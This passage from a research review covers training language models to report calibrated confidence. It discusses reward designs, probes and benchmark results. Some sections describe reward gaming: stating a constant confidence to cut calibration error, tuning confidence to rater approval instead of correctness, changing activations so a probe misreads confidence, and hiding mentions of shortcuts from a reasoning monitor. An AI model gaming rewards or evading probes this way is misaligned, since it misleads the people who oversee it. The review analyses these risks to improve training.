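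Training used 2,000 HotpotQA questions, with one answer to each, and took four minutes on four graphics cards. The ECE of Llama 3.1 8B on HotpotQA fell from 0.480 to 0.041. On four sets of questions not used in training, which covered trivia, mathematics, commonsense reasoning and misconceptions, its average ECE fell from 0.23 to 0.13 and its average AUROC rose from 0.57 to 0.66. The ECE of Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA fell less, from 0.631 to 0.421.

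Training may mostly teach models which questions are hard. Li and colleagues also trained the Llama model to rate answers from GPT-4o, a much stronger OpenAI model. Its ratings had an average ECE of 0.097 and an AUROC of 0.63, compared with 0.164 and 0.59 for GPT-4o's own stated confidence. The Llama model had no access to GPT-4o's activations, so its ratings must have come from the questions and answers rather than from self-knowledge, though they can still serve as useful warnings.

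### Habits that resist training

Reinforcement learning can reward only what a model already does at least occasionally. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, show that this is a problem for stated confidence. They sampled answers to mathematics problems from Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B before any confidence training. Fewer than 5% of the answers came with a stated confidence below 50%, and the stated values clustered at a few high numbers even when the answers were wrong.

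To see why this slows learning, let $\pi_i$ be the probability that the model states confidence $i$, $u_i$ the expected reward for stating it, and $\bar{u}$ the average reward over all the numbers it might state. Training changes the model's raw score for $i$ in proportion to

$$\pi_i\,(u_i - \bar{u}).$$

Suppose an answer is 30% likely to be right, and the model states 95% in 99 samples out of 100 and 30% in the remaining one. Stating 30% instead of 95% raises the average reward by $0.65^2 \approx 0.42$, but the expected gradient towards it is only $0.01 \times 0.99 \times 0.42 \approx 0.004$. If the model stated the two numbers equally often, the gradient would be about 25 times larger. In practice, training uses a limited number of samples, and only about 28% of groups of 32 would include at least one sample that states 30%.

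Wang and colleagues address this with a round of fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. They sample 50 answers to each question and give each answer a target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and that answer's own result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 30 of the 50 are right, the right answers get a target of 0.8 and the wrong ones 0.3. The average target is still 0.6, the same as the success rate. They then select equal numbers of answers for each target value, so the training covers the whole range. They train the model on the stated confidence in every answer, but on the reasoning only in the right ones.

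Qwen3-8B was trained on mathematics and tested on eight mathematics benchmarks and eight others, mostly factual questions and reading comprehension. The scoring reward in the table comes from *Beyond Binary Rewards*.

| | ECE, mathematics | AUROC, mathematics | ECE, other tasks | AUROC, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| Fine-tuning only | 0.14 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.61 |
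| Scoring reward only | 0.14 | 0.82 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| Both | 0.09 | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.71 |

The scoring reward alone raised AUROC on both groups of tasks, so the existing habit makes the reward less effective but doesn't cancel it. Adding the fine-tuning also improved average calibration and discrimination for four other reinforcement learning methods. Fine-tuning alone cut ECE nearly in half but worsened discrimination on the other tasks, from 0.66 to 0.61.

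The same problem may explain an uneven result in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. Its reward lowered ECE on HotpotQA from 0.53 to 0.03 for the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 0.34 to 0.23 for Qwen3-8B. If Qwen3-8B rarely stated low confidence before training, the reward had few low-confidence answers to reinforce.

### How much carries over to new tasks

These experiments all tested models on questions that weren't in the training data, but some test questions were much more similar to the training questions than others. A model trained on HotpotQA and tested on trivia is still answering short factual questions. Going from mathematics to general knowledge is a harder test, and Qwen2.5-7B trained on mathematics reached an AUROC of only 0.60 on general knowledge questions.

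ECE usually remained several times higher on new tasks than on the trained ones. One reason is that a model can learn how confident to be on its training questions without learning to lower its confidence enough on harder ones. After training with the scoring reward alone, Wang and colleagues' model was 39.1% less accurate on the harder of two mathematics tests, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. On unfamiliar tasks, the model from *Beyond Binary Rewards* also assigned confidences that added up to more than 100% to incompatible answers to the same question.

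Yu and colleagues got weaker calibration in a separate test of the scoring reward. They used it to train Llama 3.1 8B on HotpotQA, without giving the model any paragraphs to read. ECE after training was 0.18, though the AUROC of 0.69 matched the original result. The trained model also stated different confidences when it gave the same answer in several attempts, so a single stated confidence is fairly noisy.

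Most of these experiments used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. They show that small models can learn to state their confidence much more accurately, but not how much the leading models would gain or whether their developers already train them this way.

### A lower ECE that warns nobody

A model can remove its calibration error by stating its average accuracy as its confidence in every answer. Suppose half of its answers are 90% likely to be right and the other half 40%, for an average of 65%. The table shows the scoring reward it would get for three ways of stating its confidence.

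| Stated confidence | Expected reward | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 95% | 0.333 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Always 65% | 0.423 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 90% or 40%, as appropriate | 0.485 | 0 | 0.77 |

The reward is higher when the model tells the two kinds of answer apart, an advantage over training on ECE. But more than half of the possible gain comes from changing one constant to another, which is presumably easier to learn than telling the answers apart.

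Some of the trained models did little better than if they had stated the same confidence for every answer. When *Beyond Binary Rewards* applied its reward to OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, ECE on HotpotQA fell from 0.79 to 0.09, but AUROC rose only from 0.55 to 0.58. The Brier score was 0.24, which the model would also have scored by stating 61%, its accuracy, as its confidence in every answer. Qwen3-8B's Brier score was 0.28, slightly worse than a constant confidence would have scored. On new tasks, both models' stated confidence was more informative, with AUROCs of 0.65 and 0.71. Qwen2.5-7B used the full range of confidence even on HotpotQA, so the reward can teach a model to vary its confidence between answers.

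### Training without marked answers

All these methods require developers to know whether each answer is right, but they can't check this automatically for most requests to an assistant.

Leng and colleagues offer two remedies that need only the preference data developers already collect. One corrects the reward model. Using copies of responses with high and low confidence scores, as in their test for bias, they train it to prefer the high score on responses that people preferred and the low score on responses that people rejected. The other remedy leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its output. If $\hat{r}$ is the reward for a response without its confidence score, $\bar{r}$ is a running average of recent rewards and $s$ is the stated confidence from 0 to 1, the adjusted reward is

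$$r = \hat{r} + 2(\hat{r} - \bar{r})(s - 0.5).$$

For a response one point above average, full confidence adds a point and zero confidence subtracts one. For a response one point below average, these are reversed.

Both remedies reduced overconfidence in Llama 3 8B. Averaged over six tests in which the model answered without showing its working, ECE was 0.411 after ordinary PPO, 0.375 with the corrected reward model and 0.333 with the adjusted reward. The training prompts were general requests, not questions from those tests, so the effect carried over. Scores on a test of general conversation stayed close to those after ordinary PPO.

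Discrimination hardly changed, however. AUROC was 0.55 after ordinary PPO, and 0.56 and 0.54 with the two remedies. For Mistral 7B, the corrected reward model lowered ECE from 0.401 to 0.327, but AUROC also fell, from 0.54 to 0.52. The remedies made the models express less confidence overall, with little sign that they reduced it more for wrong answers than for right ones.

The form of the reward may be partly to blame. The adjusted reward is a straight line in $s$, so it pays most at one end of the scale: full confidence if the model expects to beat the average, and zero confidence if it doesn't. It never gives the model a reason to state 60%. A squared error would, but a proper scoring rule can only make the stated probability match whatever the judge decides. If a rater accepts every right answer and catches a wrong one with probability $d$, the best number to state is the chance of acceptance:

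$$q = p + (1-p)(1-d).$$

If raters approve every correct answer, an answer that is 40% likely to be right has a 52% chance of approval when they catch four errors in five, but an 88% chance when they catch only one in five. A model could therefore be perfectly calibrated about approval and still be badly overconfident about whether its answers are right. A better reward can't replace better raters, although developers could train stated confidence on questions with known answers and hope that the calibration carries over to other questions.

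### From numbers to ordinary wording

A model that has learned to give an accurate confidence percentage when asked may still write "The capital is X" with no qualification when nobody asks. Li and colleagues tested whether training also improves the confidence a model expresses in words. They still told their trained Llama model to express its uncertainty while answering, but did not ask for a number, and it wrote phrases such as "I'm fairly certain". GPT-4o estimated the confidence each response implied. Averaged over the five question sets, these estimates had an ECE of 0.148 and an AUROC of 0.68, compared with 0.191 and 0.62 for the untrained model.

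Training on numbers thus improved the wording somewhat, even though the training included no hedges. But the prompt still contained a request to express uncertainty, which few users make. GPT-4o may also have lowered some estimates because it detected a wrong answer, not because the wording sounded doubtful. Li and colleagues leave more complex conversations as an open question.

A developer could also reward a model directly for warning that it is unsure. In a separate experiment, Guo, Gu and colleagues trained a model to write an uncertainty marker whenever its reasoning reached a doubtful step. A right answer earned 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, while a wrong answer lost 2 points without the marker and earned 0 with it. If the answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is $7p - 2$ without the marker and $3.5p$ with it, so using the marker earns more on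 average when $p$ is below about 57%.

Across six sets of factual questions, the share of wrong answers that came with the marker rose from 38% to 59%. Accuracy also rose, from 18% to 29%, but much of that gain may come from formatting, because the share of responses with a proper final answer line rose from 59% to nearly 100%. The training shows that a model can learn to give warnings without being asked for a number each time. However, the instructions still told it to use the marker, and about four in ten wrong answers lacked one.

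### Reading confidence from inside

Developers could show users a confidence estimated from the model's activations or from repeated samples, instead of the confidence it states. *Beyond Binary Rewards* compared several of these estimates for the Qwen2.5-7B model trained on HotpotQA for correctness alone. The last row gives the stated confidence of the model trained with the scoring reward.

| | ECE | AUROC | ECE, new tasks | AUROC, new tasks |
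|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the last layer | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Probability of the answer tokens | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Second 7B model trained to rate answers | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Trained stated confidence | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

On new tasks, the trained statements did better than every alternative. On mathematics, however, the second model ranked answers better (AUROC 0.78 against 0.67). The probe may also have been applied to the wrong layer. When Guo, Gu and colleagues probed activations around their uncertainty marker to predict wrong answers, the signal was strongest in the middle layers.

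An internal reading has a different advantage if it plays no part in training, because the model has never been rewarded for changing it. Yu and colleagues deliberately gave up that advantage by training the agreement between samples directly. For each question, the model writes eight answers. A correct answer earns the usual point plus a bonus that grows with the number of other answers it agrees with. A wrong answer earns only a bonus, which grows with the number it disagrees with. Semantic confidence should then be high on questions the model gets right and low on the others.

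They trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 10,000 HotpotQA questions. For Llama 3.1 8B, ECE on HotpotQA fell from 0.295 to 0.098 and AUROC rose from 0.71 to 0.91. On three sets of trivia and web-search questions not used in training, average ECE fell only from 0.13 to 0.11, while average AUROC rose from 0.76 to 0.81. Accuracy on HotpotQA was 27%, compared with 31% after training on correctness alone.

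Rewarding correct answers was again essential. When the researchers rewarded only the pattern of agreement among answers, accuracy fell to about 3% within 2,000 training examples, because a model that is nearly always wrong can earn that reward by giving a different wrong answer each time. Even the full method doesn't help someone who reads a single answer, since the doubt appears only across several samples.

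Yu and colleagues checked their result with four other ways of estimating confidence from samples. The trained models did better than both the untrained and the correctness-only models in 23 of 24 comparisons. But all four estimates used the same samples, so we can't tell from them whether confidence read from activations would also have improved.

This method ties the reading to known answers, which keeps the target accurate. A developer without an answer key might instead train a model to state a confidence $q$ that matches the confidence $s$ a probe reads from its activations, with a penalty of $(q-s)^2$. If the model states 95% and the probe reads 40%, training can remove the penalty either by teaching the model to state 40% or by changing its activations until the probe reads 95%. Both changes earn the same reward. Reading $s$ from a frozen copy of the model would prevent the second.

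Rewarding answers that a probe rates as confident would be riskier still, because the model could earn the reward by losing the pattern the probe detects. Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning had a similar effect, making mentions of shortcuts rarer but not the shortcuts themselves. None of the experiments above trained a model against a probe, so it is unclear how easily this would happen with confidence. A developer could test this by training with one probe, then fitting a new one on freshly marked answers and checking whether the two still agree.
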